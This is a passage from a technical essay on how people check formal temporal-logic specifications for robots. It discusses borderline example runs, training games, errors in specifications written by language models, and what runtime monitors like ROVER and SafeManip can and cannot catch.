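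The published tests provide little evidence of how often people would make such mistakes. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), the user chooses between two machine-written versions of a requirement by judging a case that separates them, such as whether someone may insert an empty element. In the experiments, a program that knew the correct version answered instead of a user. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) extends the idea to more than two candidates. For each candidate formula, it generates runs that only that formula accepts and runs that the formula rejects but another candidate accepts. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) applies a similar approach to Alloy, a language for describing how data is organised. The candidates there may come from different experts or from a repair program.

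### Showing runs that barely satisfy the formula

Siu and colleagues also propose having a program show example runs that a specification permits, which can be done even with only one specification. Random examples work well if bad runs are common. Of the 34 eight-move routes that the faulty grid specification permits, 32 lose, so one or two random examples would almost certainly reveal the fault. But if only 1% of the permitted runs were bad, 20 random examples would include a bad one 18% of the time.

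Hurley and colleagues suggest using the robustness margin to choose which example runs to show people. A varied set of runs that barely satisfy the formula might help people notice edge cases they would otherwise overlook.

On the small grid, suppose the hazard clause requires the distance to (2,2) to stay above 0, counting a diagonal step as one square. The two edge routes never come closer than two squares, so their margin on this clause is 2. The 32 losing routes come within one square, so their margin is 1. A program that looks for the smallest margin will pick a losing route, and the fault is easy to see.

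This stops working if the program uses the margin of the whole formula. If the goal clause requires the distance to (4,4) to fall below 1 at some time, its margin is 1 for every route that arrives. The whole formula's margin is the smaller of the two clauses' margins, so it is 1 for both safe and losing routes and does not lead the program to pick a losing one.

| Fault in the grid specification | What has the smallest margin | Does the display reveal the fault? |
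| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard clause too weak, margin of that clause alone | routes next to the hazard | yes |
| Hazard clause too weak, margin of the whole formula | all permitted routes tie | only by luck |
| Deadline of 40 steps instead of 30 | all permitted routes tie | only by luck |
| No hazard clause at all | all permitted routes tie | only by luck |

In the third row, the hazard clause is sound, so every permitted route stays on the edge. A robot that wanders back and forth and arrives at step 36 loses, but it has the same margin as one that goes straight to the goal. A program could fix this by also ranking routes by how much time they have left, and could fix the problem in the second row by ranking each clause separately. The last row is harder to fix because nothing in the formula indicates the missing condition. A reviewer could find it by luck on this grid, where 68 of the 70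 eight-move routes lose without a hazard clause, but would be much less likely to do so in a warehouse where the missing rule concerns one doorway.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests of a robot arm show a similar problem with real data. The arm had to push a bowl across a table, and a formula required it to stay above a certain height whenever its sensor registered contact. Runs in which the arm touched the bowl had margins near 0. Runs in which it never touched the bowl had margins of about 80, because the contact sensor stayed far below its threshold. A display of the smallest margins would hide exactly the runs in which the robot never pushed anything. (The two groups are so far apart partly because one margin is in sensor units and the other is a height.)

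Nobody seems to have tested whether showing people borderline runs improves their verdicts. If the intent is already written in a formal language, borderline runs are unnecessary because a program can search directly for a run that violates it.

### Training people to find bad runs

Both MIT papers propose training people to look for edge cases. Siu and colleagues point out that courses in formal methods include little practice at checking specifications by hand, beyond working with very small formulas or matching single runs to a specification. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors, quality-assurance staff and lawyers.

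Existing teaching tools mostly teach people to read formulas. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game for people with no background in logic. The player is a magician whose spells work only when a temporal-logic formula is true. Each turn, the player can change up to two of four on/off runes, and the turns build up a run, or sequence of states. Enemies also have formulas, which trigger extra attacks. The first level has no temporal operators, and later levels introduce operators about the past, then operators about the future.

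Players have to make their own formulas true and their enemies' formulas false, so the game gives them practice at constructing both satisfying and violating runs, which many exercises do not. However, none of the cards currently uses UNTIL, the operator that caused the most trouble in Greenman and colleagues' study. Bisping and colleagues present the game as an introduction to logic and do not report measuring what players learn.

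Even mastering the game doesn't give players practice at validation, which requires finding a run that satisfies the formula but still has a bad outcome. A training game for validation could reverse the goal of the capture-the-flag experiments and reward players for losing without breaking the rules. The participant who imagined a "suicidal" robot came up with this exercise on their own. An experiment could give half of the participants an hour of this training and then test everyone on new specifications, including some sound ones, to check that the training doesn't just make people reject more specifications.

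### Specifications written by language models

People increasingly have to check specifications they didn't write, because language models can translate requirements into formulas. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a model to do this for STL. On two test sets, 68% and 60% of its output matched the reference formulas. That measure compares symbols, so it can penalise a correct formula that is written differently from the reference. In 100 of the model's formulas, Fang and colleagues counted 15 errors in operators, 18 in numbers and 6 in basic conditions, as well as 14 cases of redundancy. The model is small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

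One of their examples, from an earlier model, shows how small such an error can look. The requirement was that whenever one signal is below 0.2, another "remains" below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. The model wrote EVENTUALLY[1,3] instead of ALWAYS[1,3], so the second signal needs to be below 0.3 only once in that interval.

Five annotators who knew STL then compared the new model's formulas with those of older systems. They preferred the new ones in 53% to 64% of comparisons and the older ones in 12% to 20%, and the rest were ties. These comparisons show which system is better, but they don't measure how often an annotator would have approved a wrong formula.

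Other studies of people and machine-written specifications have the same limitation. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications of 14 program functions from 1 to 5 for how well they explained the program and captured its purpose. The ratings for the new system's specifications did not differ significantly from those for the correct ones, but such ratings were a poor guide to completeness in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven students using an AI tool succeeded on 86% of their tasks, but these involved writing specifications that a verification program would accept, so the study doesn't measure checking either. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment is still the closest to a real test of checking, because its participants had to accept or reject specifications with known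 faults.

A verification program can't replace the human check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) distinguishes specifications that a program can verify from specifications that match the requirement. If a model reads faulty code before writing the specification, the specification may describe what the code does instead of what the code should do. The code will then pass verification because the specification contains the same fault.

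Language models can also write the tests. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) studies their use in generating test cases for Alloy specifications from requirements. This could save people a lot of work, but if one model writes both the specification and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of the requirement.

### Dividing the work between programs and people

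Many researchers propose that programs test whether runs conform to a specification while people decide what the specification should be. Runtime monitors avoid the errors people make when they are tired or misread the UNTIL operator. But this division leaves people with validation, which they do inaccurately, instead of trace matching, which they do fairly accurately.

In ROVER, the method by Sakano and colleagues, a program computes how often and how badly a controller breaks each rule. People write and translate the rules, decide how important each one is, and set the thresholds for a "severe" violation. Sakano and colleagues show that retraining raised compliance with all six of their rules, but they report no test of whether people do these tasks correctly.

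Two of the TurtleBot rules show why such a test is needed. The rule against long sharp turns, which is meant to reduce wheel wear, requires a gentle stretch of six steps to begin within 50 steps of any sharp turn. A robot that repeatedly turned sharply for 50 steps and then gently for 6 would satisfy the rule while turning sharply 89% of the time. Another rule requires a robot within 0.5 metres of an obstacle to move away within 50 steps. The robot may step back for a moment and return, so it could spend 50 of every 51 steps near the obstacle. A monitor would report full compliance in both cases, though the trained robot may never behave this way.

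People can also make mistakes when they act on the program's results. Sakano and colleagues' text gives a compliance rate of 18% for the rule about lingering near obstacles, but their tables give 45% for that rule and 18% for the time limit. This may be a writing error, but a regulator who made the same mistake would ask the designers to fix the lingering instead of the more frequent time-limit violations.

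In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of work to robot arms in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. They wrote ten formula templates, drawing on a US workplace-safety manual and the US food-hygiene code, and a program fills in the objects for each of 90 tasks. Monitors found safety violations even in runs that completed their task, which a success rate would have missed. Huang and colleagues do not mention any independent readers when they describe how they wrote the templates.

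A reader might have questioned the containment template, ALWAYS (if transfer, then EVENTUALLY contained), which Huang and colleagues illustrate with water that "stays in a cup". The formula only requires the water to be in the cup at one moment, so it permits a later spill unless the definition of "transfer" or "contained" rules that out. The language model made a similar mistake with "remains".

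Programs can also describe a controller's behaviour and leave people to judge whether it is acceptable. Yuasa and colleagues do this with STL formulas, but they haven't yet tested the formulas on readers. Their results also show that a formula's fit to the data can't replace a reader's judgement. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a chaser, an older decision-tree method produced a formula that is satisfied if the robot eventually reaches the goal, the chaser or a hazard. This formula allows the chaser to catch the robot, yet it classified 98% of runs correctly, slightly more than the 97% for Yuasa and colleagues' method, which usually found the sensible rule.

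All these methods still require somebody to validate the specification, though arguably only once. SafeManip's ten templates cover 90 tasks, so an organisation could have several people spend days on each template, looking for cases where it fails and examining runs on which it and a plausible alternative give different verdicts. It could never spend that much time on each run. But any fault the reviewers miss will affect every task that uses the template.

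An organisation can partly protect itself by having people watch some of the runs that the monitor has passed. Suppose 5% of those runs are unacceptable, and a person notices the problem in 80% of the unacceptable ones. If people watch 60 passed runs, they have about a 91% chance of catching at least one bad run. This check covers only what the current controller does, so the organisation would have to repeat it after every round of training.
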